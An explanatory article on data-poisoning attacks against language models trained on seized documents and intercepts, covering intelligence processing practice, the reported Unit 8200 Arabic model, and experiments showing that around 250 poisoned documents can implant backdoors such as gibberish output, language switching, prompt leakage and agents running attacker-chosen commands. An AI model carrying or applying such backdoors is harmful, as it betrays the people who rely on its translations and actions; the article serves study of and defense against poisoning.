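# How few poisoned documents can implant behaviors in language models fine-tuned on captured material

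## Seized documents and intercepts as training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker writes or alters some of the examples that a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model does something its owner does not want. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and much machine translation, are open to this attack because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read, and strangers wrote most of it.

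When an intelligence service trains a model on captured material, meaning the documents it seizes and the communications it intercepts, the people it is studying have written part of the training data. Some of them have good reason to mislead the service. Researchers usually picture a different attacker, who plants text on the public internet and waits for an AI company to collect it.

Experiments published since 2025 suggest that an attacker can implant a behavior with a small and roughly fixed number of crafted documents, about 250 in the best-known study, however much clean text surrounds them, rather than having to write a sizable fraction of the data. No public experiment has tried this with real captured material. Whether the result carries over depends on how intelligence services turn captured text into training data, if they do so at all, and on how much of each training example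 the adversary writes.

### How a service works through captured text

US agencies call the processing and analysis of seized material document and media exploitation, or DOMEX. *The National Media Exploitation Center (NMEC) is the DNI Center for DOMEX*, from the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), defines DOMEX as the processing, translation, analysis and dissemination of paper documents and electronic media that the US government physically holds and that are not publicly available. The definition excludes intercepted calls and messages because signals-intelligence agencies collect them separately, but, as with seized documents, someone has to sort and translate them, extract the names and summarize the contents.

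The US military's Combined Media Processing Center-Qatar (2005) described this work in its standing operating procedures. Warehouse staff put incoming material into numbered boxes and sample a batch before choosing it for processing. Linguists then triage each box. They throw out trash and items of no intelligence value, summarize each folder's contents, mark its priority and label it with a number from Harmony, the US database of captured documents. Other crews prepare the pages, scan them and check the images. Next, a translation team opens the electronic record, writes a summary with explanatory comments, enters lists of names into a template and fills in a screening form. Full or partial translation is a further step. The translator sets the translation aside and then reviews it before it goes through quality-control and administrative reviews, in that order. Audio follows a similar process,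 except that staff first listen and write a "gist", a short account of what the speakers said.

The name lists are a manual version of information extraction, which turns text into fields such as person, place, date and event that an analyst can search and count. Language models now do sorting, translation, extraction and summarization, and the old manual process left ready-made examples of these tasks. A linguist who worked through a folder in Qatar produced pages paired with summaries, lists of names and sometimes full English translations, all checked by a second person. No public evidence shows that anyone has trained a model on those records, but such pairs are the kind of data one would want for training.

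Soldiers and analysts encounter more foreign-language material than the available linguists can handle, which creates pressure to automate. *Multilingual Automatic Document Classification, Analysis and Translation*, from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, uses this shortage to justify one research program. Institutions have also moved toward automation. The National Media Exploitation Center was created in 2001 to coordinate the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and others as they analyzed the papers, photographs and video that US forces collected in Afghanistan and other war zones. By February 2026 the DIA had merged it with the agency's open-source center, according to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026). Scott Kirkpatrick, the DIA's director for science and technology, said one reason was that the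 two centers had not been making integrated investments in AI and machine learning. He did not say whether the merged center trains models on captured files or only uses models to process them.

In an Army journal article quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Document Exploitation as a New Intelligence Discipline*, Col. Joseph M. Cox argued that the true significance of DOMEX is that terrorists, criminals and other adversaries "never expected their material to be captured". People who do not expect their documents to be captured have no reason to write them for a captor. That assumption fails with poisoning, because the author expects the documents to be captured and used to train a model.

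### Why train a general model further

A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of general text. A developer can then train it further in two ways. Continued pretraining applies the same next-word training to raw text from a new domain. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of an input and the desired output, such as an Arabic message and its English translation. The output in each pair is called the target side.

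Intelligence services have reason to train models on seized documents and intercepts, which may be the largest sample they can get of a dialect, an armed group's jargon, or a language with little text online. Written Arabic on the internet is largely the formal standard language, while people on the telephone speak Palestinian, Lebanese or some other regional Arabic, and a model trained on few examples of those dialects will misread them. An armed group may also have its own terms for units, weapons and places, and may give ordinary words special meanings.

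Secrecy adds a practical reason to fine-tune. A service that will not send intercepts to an outside company has to run a model on its own closed network, and once it has the hardware and a model whose weights it can modify, further training is a natural next step. The service could instead leave the model as it is and supply a glossary of code words with each document. Because this involves no training, someone who wrote the captured text could not use it to alter the model itself. There is little public information about how services choose between these options.

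### The Unit 8200 model

In the best-documented case of training on captured text, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, had been building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian communications. Their Guardian article of 6 March 2025, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, came from a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. The fullest version available is +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

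Three Israeli security sources with knowledge of the project confirmed to the reporters that the model existed. Much of the rest comes from an on-the-record speech at a machine-learning conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. The speaker, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's lead, said his team tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". He said the army set up a team after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that OpenAI refused to give it direct access to the underlying model or to let the unit install it on an offline system. He also said existing models could handle only standard Arabic. The work sped up after October 2023, when specialists from technology companies joined the unit as reservists. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had taken part during reserve duty.

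The evidence that the project exists is fairly good. It comes from anonymous insiders, a named officer speaking in public, and a named executive with no obvious motive to invent the story. The evidence for the size of the corpus is weaker, since only one source put it at 100 billion words of Arabic. +972 Magazine reports that surveillance of Palestinians supplied this "in part", but nobody has said how large a part. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the investigation, adds that the model was trained on Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic, and specifically on the military terminology of armed groups.

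A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,300 years to read 100 billion words, so software has to do nearly all the vetting a corpus of that size receives.

The reported selection of text is also the opposite of the practice in Qatar, where linguists discarded anything without intelligence value. One security source gave +972 Magazine the example of a phone call in which someone tells a friend to come outside because he is waiting by the school. An analyst has no use for such a call, but for training a model, the source said, "it's gold", because it is one more sample of how people talk. Training therefore uses text that analysts would otherwise have no reason to open.

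The sources said the purpose was a chatbot that could go through large quantities of surveillance material and answer questions about particular people. Unit 8200 already had smaller language models that sort information, transcribe conversations and translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew. According to +972 Magazine's sources, commanders in the West Bank use these models to read raw intelligence without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centers, and to pick out suspects for arrest. A commander who doesn't know Arabic has no way to notice a bad translation. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking highly personal information from people suspected of no crime to train a tool that might later help establish suspicion.

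The army has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. It declined to answer the investigators' specific questions, citing "the sensitive nature of the information", and said that its use of technological tools goes through a rigorous process led by professionals. Its spokesperson similarly told the Jerusalem Post that the army could not provide details of specific means and methods, including how it processes information.

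The reports leave open several details that matter a good deal for poisoning, including whether Unit 8200 trained a model from scratch or continued training an existing one, how many parameters it has (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and how the unit filtered the text. They also leave unclear how telephone calls were transcribed, a step required before a language model can learn from them. Software probably did this, given the scale, and the unit's smaller models were already capable of it. If so, the spellings in the transcripts came from the software, as did some wrong words where it misheard the speaker. Text messages need no transcription, so the model would learn from exactly what the sender typed.

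The investigators also could not determine whether the army had put the model to use; it was still in training in the second half of 2024. A New York Times report, summarized in Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, describes an Arabic language model from a Unit 8200 innovation hub known as the Studio. A chatbot built on that model analyzed reactions across Arabic-speaking countries after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. The chatbot sometimes failed on current slang, and intelligence officers who specialize in dialects had to refine it. This may well be the same model, or an early version of it, which would suggest that the army did use it. However, the summary does not mention a corpus of 100 billion words, and it lists social media posts as well as text messages among the things the chatbot analyzed.

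Later reports describe related systems but don't establish what became of the large Arabic model. In September 2025 Microsoft cut its ties with Unit 8200, as Ynetnews reported, while the army continued its AI work with other large companies. In December, Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions* described a new AI Division in which the army trains language models on data about combat, logistics and manpower. The army created the division partly to keep that training in one place for data security. Those data sound like the army's own records, which Israeli soldiers and officials would have written. In March 2026 Haaretz reported on an army "information and operational AI factory" that transcribes radio traffic as it comes in. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *كيف تستغل إسرائيل الذكاء الاصطناعي في العدوان على إيران ولبنان؟*, which relays that report in Arabic, adds that the army prefers open-source models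 to depending on outside companies.

### Research programs and their stand-in data

American programs have published far more about their data, but most of what they published is not captured text. The clearest example is MADCAT, the DARPA program behind the complaint about scarce linguists. It ran for five years and aimed to turn images of foreign-language documents into English that people who read only English could use, according to *Multilingual Automatic Document Classification and Translation Evaluation* by NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests. The developers also meant the English text to be processed by other software. *MADCAT Phase 1, 2, and 3 Composite Evaluation Set*, by Lee, Ismael and colleagues, lists summarization and information extraction among these later processes, so a translation error could pass into a summary or a table of names.

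DARPA justified MADCAT by pointing to captured papers and computer files, but the training data came from elsewhere. The University of Pennsylvania's Linguistic Data Consortium collected handwritten pages in Arabic and Chinese, scanned them, marked the position of each line and word, and had the content transcribed and translated, according to its *Multilingual Automatic Document Classification, Analysis and Translation (MADCAT)*. The text in the third-phase Arabic set came from weblogs, newswire and newsgroups, according to Lee (2013), in *MADCAT Phase 3 Training Set*. Avignon University's *MADCAT (Multilingual Automatic Document Classification Analysis and Translation)* puts the Arabic corpus at about 42,000 page images and 750,000 lines of handwriting from 305 writers. If a handwritten line holds ten words, that is 7.5 million words, less than one ten-thousandth the size of the corpus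 attributed to Unit 8200. The consortium published the evaluation data for the first three phases, also handwritten Arabic, in 2026, long after the project ended, according to Lee (2026), in *MADCAT Phases 1-3 Composite Evaluation Set*.

DARPA's LORELEI program also paid for translated text in languages with little training data. *LORELEI Multiway Translated Text*, an entry in the international language-data registry ISLRN, describes news text, everyday phrases and sentences chosen to represent linguistic structures, which professional and crowd-sourced translators translated into other languages. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a related program, MATERIAL, which aimed to build a system that takes an English query, searches text and speech in a language with little training data, and returns English summaries of what it finds.

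These programs show what a careful dataset for the job looks like. They are poor evidence about the risk of poisoning, because the organizers choose the text and hire the writers, so adversaries have no part in producing the data. A system trained on hand-copied newswire may later process a seized notebook, but the notebook's author had no influence over the system's training.

The same distinction applies to newer tools. Riverside Research, an American contractor, has deployed a prototype called Forest, a secure language model that translates, summarizes and tags foreign-language files from recovered devices. It planned to give Forest to several squadrons of the Air Force's intelligence center. The company describes the model as a triage aid and does not mention training it on the recovered files. Unit 8200's smaller models also seem not to have been trained on captured material, since +972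 Magazine reports that the large model, unlike them, was trained on the unit's store of Palestinian conversations.

Poisoning requires a training step. A model that only processes captured text can still make mistakes on it, and a hidden instruction in a document might steer the model while it reads that document, but its parameters do not change. The large Unit 8200 model is the only system that reporters have described in any detail as learning from captured text. Intelligence services rarely publish such things, so the lack of other reports is weak evidence that no other systems exist. An agency can easily start training on captured material, perhaps without anyone deciding to, if it saves a model's translations, has linguists correct them and uses the corrected versions to improve the next model.

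### Three training routes

How much an adversary could do depends on what the model learns from, and there are three main possibilities.

The first route is **continued pretraining on raw captured text**. The service feeds in unedited messages, letters or transcripts, and the model learns to predict each next word. Nobody supplies separate answers, so the adversary may have written every word the model learns from at this stage. The reported Unit 8200 corpus is the closest example, whether the unit started with an existing model or trained one from scratch. Most of the people in that corpus, though, were presumably talking to their families and not thinking about any model.

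The second route is fine-tuning on captured documents paired with translations, summaries or lists of names written by the service's own linguists. The procedures in Qatar would yield such pairs, and MADCAT and LORELEI produced them from harmless text. The adversary writes only the input. The linguist determines what output the model learns to give for a strange sentence, but a faithful translation reproduces the document's peculiarities. Linguist-written pairs are also expensive, which keeps these datasets small.

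**Route 3 is fine-tuning on pairs whose target side is machine-made or found in the captured files.** A service short of linguists can run captured documents through an existing model and train a second, usually smaller, model on the results. No one has to read either half. The service can also look for existing pairs, such as a manual in two languages, a message forwarded with its translation, or a long report that opens with its author's summary. Researchers have gathered translations this way for decades. Resnik (2003) described STRAND, a system that mined the web for pages in parallel translation. It matched pages by their structure and by a measure of whether their contents were equivalent, and it produced a sizable collection for a language pair that had few such resources. Applied to seized files, the same method would accept a pair in which the adversary wrote both the input and the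 supposedly correct answer.

Real projects probably mix these routes. A service might continue pretraining on a million raw messages to teach the dialect, then fine-tune on ten thousand translations from its linguists and a larger batch of machine translations. Some pairs fall between routes 2 and 3. In post-editing, a linguist corrects a machine's draft, as the Linguistic Data Consortium's staff did when they supported the MADCAT evaluations. Whether a post-edited translation deserves as much trust as one a linguist wrote depends on how closely the editor compared it with the original, and a tired editor will tend to leave fluent English unchanged.

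### The vocabulary of poisoning experiments

A poisoned document, or poisoned example, is a training text that someone has written or altered so that a model trained on it learns something the model's owner does not want. The aim is often a backdoor, a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or something less visible. Ordinary quality tests tend to miss backdoors because the model behaves as usual on inputs without the trigger.

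Suppose a service fine-tunes a model to translate Arabic messages into English. Among its training pairs are some that a hostile author has managed to corrupt, and from them the model learns to leave the date out of its translation whenever a certain rare phrase appears in the message. The phrase is the trigger and the missing date is the implanted behavior. The poison count is the absolute number of corrupted pairs, and the poison share is that number as a fraction of all the training data. The two come apart as soon as the service collects more clean text:

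| | Original training set | After the service adds clean pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All training pairs | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Poison count | 100 | 100 |
| Poison share | 0.2% | 0.02% |

To measure the backdoor, a tester gives the model 200 new messages that contain both the trigger phrase and a date. The attack success rate is the percentage of these messages on which the implanted behavior appears, so if 170 of the translations omit the date, the rate is 85%. Translation models sometimes drop dates even without a backdoor, so the tester also runs the same 200 messages with the phrase removed for comparison. If 4 of those translations omit the date, the background rate is 2%.

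The service could then train a fresh model on the larger set. If the backdoor depends on the share of poisoned examples, the tenfold dilution should weaken it and the attack success rate should drop well below 85%. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, the rate should stay about the same, and the 450,000 additional clean pairs will have given no protection. Experimenters have to vary the share and the number separately to tell which matters, and older studies that reported only a percentage often did not.

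A rare trigger phrase may appear only in the poisoned pairs, but a common one will also appear in honest pairs, where the translation keeps the date. This overlap is called a collision, and the honest pairs weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. Trigger-free poisoning uses no special phrase and shifts the model's behavior on ordinary inputs. For example, the model might translate one organization's name a little more favorably wherever it occurs. Without a trigger to test, there is no attack success rate in the strict sense, so the experimenter has to compare the poisoned model's ordinary output with that of a model trained on clean data.

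## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

### When researchers counted in percentages

Before 2025, researchers studying pretraining data poisoning generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. In effect, they assumed that corrupting a model trained on ten times as much text would require ten times as much poisoned text, so the feasibility of an attack depended on how large a share an outsider could realistically control.

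*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how attackers could poison ten popular datasets. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and people who use one download the images again. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can therefore serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. Developers also train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which capture articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could alter an article shortly before it is captured. The snapshot would keep the change even if a moderator reversed it minutes later.

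The team altered no public dataset. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain method and found none. To test whether poisoning such a small share of a dataset would have an effect, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained an image model on that copy. The attack changed the model's label for a targeted image 60% of the time. The author of a captured document needs neither method, because the service collects the text.

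Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what an attacker could do to a language model by controlling 0.1% of its pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They considered 0.1% realistic because an attacker could, on a conservative estimate, alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose training recipe they followed. Such an attacker could therefore alter a little under 0.3% of OLMo's dataset.

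They then turned every model into a chatbot by training it further on clean data, first on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four implanted behaviors were still measurable afterwards. With one trigger present, the models produced gibberish in up to 100% of cases. With another, they repeated text from their instructions that an operator might want to keep private. The third behavior needed no trigger. The models favored one product over a rival, or a false statement over a true one, whenever a question touched on that comparison. The fourth behavior, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. Its trigger still disturbed the output, often making it incoherent, but the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

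For the gibberish backdoor, Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller shares of poisoned data. 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was clear down to 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens, and these runs could not show whether the share or the amount of poison mattered.

The difference is large in practice because developers train bigger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called "Chinchilla-optimal", is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters would train on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. If poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens would take about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

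### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. With three poison counts for each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size, there were 24 configurations. The team trained each one three times with different random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

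The pretraining experiments used the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text with the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor largely because they could test for it during pretraining. They could not have done this with a backdoor for harmful requests, because a model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text with or without a trigger.

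They measured gibberish by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. For an output of N tokens to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. Fluent text has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, while random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 clean text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded by that point. The main result is therefore a difference in perplexity rather than an attack success rate, although the text after the trigger was plainly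 nonsense in the published samples.

One hundred documents failed at every model size, while 250 worked at every size, with perplexity increases above 200 by the end of training. The poison was a tiny part of the data:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens.
- For the 600M model, 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training data.
- For the 13B model, 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%, or one poisoned token in roughly 620,000.

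The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor did not weaken. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. In the charts Anthropic published with its plain-language account, the 2B, 7B and 13B models poisoned with 250 documents finish with perplexity increases of roughly 400 to 500, compared with about 240 for the 600M model. With 500 documents, all four sizes finish with similar increases.

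The same charts give a rough idea of where the threshold lies. In the 250-document runs, the 2B model's perplexity began to rise about 45% of the way through training and the 600M model's at about 75%, with the two larger models in between. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, the 2B and 600M models had seen roughly 110 and 190 of them by those points. Of the three counts tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, but the true minimum for this backdoor may be well below it. Some models began to respond soon after 100 documents, so the failure at 100 looks less like a sharp boundary.

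In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and double the data help separate these two effects because they change the amount of clean text but not the model's size. Perplexity rose after about the same number of poisoned documents in all of these runs. This is good evidence that dilution had little effect, but the runs cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smallest models.

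The earlier results fit the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect with 100,000 tokens and a clear effect with a million, the two lowest amounts they tried. The 420,000 tokens that sufficed here lie between those amounts. The comparison is loose because their poisoned documents were shorter and they measured the backdoor after chatbot training.

### Switching from English to German

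Gibberish may be unusually easy to implant because a model only has to break down to produce it. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a behavior that leaves the output coherent, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To avoid full training runs, they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They loaded a 6.9B model from halfway through and resumed its pretraining with poisoned passages mixed in. If a service continued pretraining an existing model on intercepts, the process would resemble this more than training from scratch, although the clean text here came from the model's original data rather than a new domain.

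The runs lasted 300 steps, each of which processed a batch of 1,024 passages and adjusted the model's parameters once. Between 0.1% and 5% of the passages in each run were poisoned, or about 300 to 15,000 passages. Souly and colleagues compared the runs at the point where each had processed the same number of poisoned passages. The attack success rates were similar, even though the runs with a lower share of poison had by then processed up to fifty times as much text.

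The researchers also varied how much clean text came before the poison. They took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches and trained each on batches containing only poisoned passages. When the copies were trained at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, all three had a strong backdoor after four batches. With the learning rates that Pythia's developers had used, the earliest copy gave noisier results.

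Four full batches hold 4,096 poisoned passages, about sixteen times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The number needed therefore depends on the behavior and on how the poison is arranged, even if it hardly depends on the amount of clean text. When Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poison, the denser batches needed more poisoned passages to reach the same attack success rate. They suggest that the model must update its parameters on poison a certain number of times, and that each batch produces only one update however much poison it holds, but they did not test this directly. They expect batch density to matter little for a real attacker, whose documents would be thinly spread.

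To summarize the trend, Souly and colleagues had software search for the simplest equation that fit the Pythia results:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison. If β counts fully poisoned batches, which matches the measurements, the equation gives a success rate of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. The equation does not include the size of the clean dataset. Souly and colleagues caution that many equations can fit the same points and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the software is allowed to use, so the formula describes these runs but is a poor basis for predicting others.

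The backdoor was hard to notice from the model's ordinary performance because a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger, which a tester might have noticed. A short period of clean training made the switching more specific to the actual trigger.

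More clean training also weakened the backdoor, though slowly. Souly and colleagues continued training without poison for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and how much the attack success rate fell depended on how they had arranged the poison earlier. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was stronger after 3,000 steps. They had only three arrangements and drew no general rule from them. For a service, the order of training could matter because poison that enters early is followed by more clean text than poison in the last batch of documents.

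### How far the rule might extend

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues above that size. The models also trained on a modest amount of text per parameter. The doubled runs reached 40 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run. A full run uses around 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter for a 7B model. These results don't show whether 250 documents would still be enough after that much clean text.

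Both behaviors were also simple. The model had to produce nonsense or change language, without having to judge what the input was about. Mistranslating one organization's name only in messages about a meeting would require that judgment. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviors need more poisoned documents. They found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, including for a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

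They did little to test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive later training. In one small experiment, they trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. However, these examples opposed the implanted behavior, and someone who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to write them. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived chatbot training that was not designed to remove it, so the evidence on persistence is mixed even for simple behaviors.

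### A harder behavior and a full training process

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both the complexity and the persistence of backdoors. They built agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, and tried to implant a backdoor that made an agent run a command the attacker chose. They pretrained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text. Each model then went through three stages of clean training: training on sample conversations and tasks, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and software rewards correct results.

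At that high dose, the backdoor survived. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in a user's normal request, the 4B agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts by this measure and on 50.9% of single attempts. When the trigger was a rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. The two triggers appeared in different tests, which may explain part of the gap. The file path came up in requests to set up software, where running such a command is plausible, whereas the rare string was attached to unrelated tasks. Clean models never ran the attacker's command in either test.

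Larger models were more vulnerable to the file-path trigger. The 32-attempt success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6B to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. All three sizes had the same poison count and share, so model size mattered here, unlike with gibberish. Each figure is an average of three runs, which differed widely. At 1.7B, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

How the documents conveyed the behavior made an even bigger difference. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the behavior in sample conversations with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. After all the later training, the 4B agents that had learned from sample conversations produced the behavior on 3.2% of the file-path prompts, against 92.7% for those that had learned from prose. The prose-trained agents also responded to paths that had never appeared in the poison, so they had learned to recognize a category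 rather than just memorizing particular strings. This makes captured documents harder to screen, because a rule stated in a report or a letter looks much less odd than a staged conversation with a chatbot.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison, using the prose documents and one run per setting. Their results after the last training stage were:

| Poison count | Model size | Trigger | Training tokens | Poison share | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts |
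| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.6B | Rare string | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7B | Rare string | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 0.6B | File path | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7B | File path | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 4B | File path | 100 billion | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6B | Rare string | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4B | Rare string | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
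| 2,500 | 0.6B | File path | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7B | File path | 40 billion | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.6B | Rare string | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7B | Rare string | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4B | Rare string | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

All five attempts with 250 documents failed, but they did not quite repeat the earlier experiment because the documents were much shorter. If 2,500 of them made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, each averaged about 200 tokens, and 250 came to only 50,000 tokens. The runs with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, are closer in volume to the 420,000 tokens used by Souly and colleagues. The best of those runs succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single attempts. Neither team varied document length separately, so it is unclear whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more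 to an attacker. Anthropic notes that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer.

The table does not show whether the number of poisoned documents still matters more than their share of the training data for this behavior. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. If only the number mattered, the three rates should be similar, and if only the share mattered, the 0.6B model should have the highest. Neither happened, but each result comes from one run, and runs varied so much in the main experiment that the pattern could easily be noise. Repeating the runs with the same number of poisoned documents in corpora of several sizes would be a useful test.

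The reason 250 documents failed is also unclear. The behavior may need more examples, or the later training may have erased what the model learned from so few. Measurements taken right after pretraining cannot distinguish these explanations, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Even at the full 0.1% dose, the 4B models ran the command on few rare-string prompts until after the first stage of later training.

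In the 250-document study, Souly and colleagues report that their language-switching backdoor nearly disappeared after later training, and they say they demonstrated no attack that persists through realistic later training. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive chatbot training. The 250-document figure applies to simple behaviors in models straight out of pretraining. A service that continued pretraining on raw intercepts and then fine-tuned the model to translate would add a stage that the study's 72 models never went through.

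In all of these experiments, the poisoned documents contained the behavior as gibberish, German text or a written rule. According to Souly and colleagues, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025) instead used mathematical optimization to make a model learn responses to particular prompts when neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training text. Searching the corpus for either would then find nothing.

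## Fine-tuning experiments and the number of examples each behavior needed

Fine-tuning sets are small compared with pretraining corpora, so a modest number of poisoned documents can make up a noticeable share of one. Adding clean examples lowers that share, but experiments since 2025 suggest that, as in pretraining, this does little to stop the poison from working when the two are shuffled together. In the same experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed varied widely by behavior, from a few dozen for some to nearly a thousand for one.

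### Counts from before 2025

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried to make a model treat a film character's name as a sign of approval. They fine-tuned T5, an older text model, on a large collection of instruction datasets, with between 20 and 400 poisoned examples spread evenly over five of them. They inserted the name into negative texts from tasks the model had not trained on and counted how often the model labeled them positive. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough.

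A name is a plausible trigger for captured text, which contains many names. But the experiment doesn't show whether the same 100 examples would work among ten times as many clean ones. Souly and colleagues reviewed this and other early fine-tuning attacks and found that none had tested how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

### Diluting the poison with clean examples

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to answer harmful questions it would normally refuse. Their training sets contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples in which a harmful question ended with the trigger and the answer complied. Each set had as many refusals as poisoned examples, and ordinary instructions made up the rest. The team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000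 examples, trained five models for each setting, and highlighted the median.

The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the poison count. The team plotted the Llama results without listing the counts, but they also fitted an equation to them:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the poison count. As β rises, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 86%. According to the equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Whatever the target success rate, an attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples for this hundredfold increase in data.

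These counts are rough because the published coefficients are rounded and the caution about the Pythia equation also applies here. A companion equation for GPT-3.5-turbo, with coarser rounding, gives 30 to 40 examples, whereas the team's description of the results gives 50 to 90.

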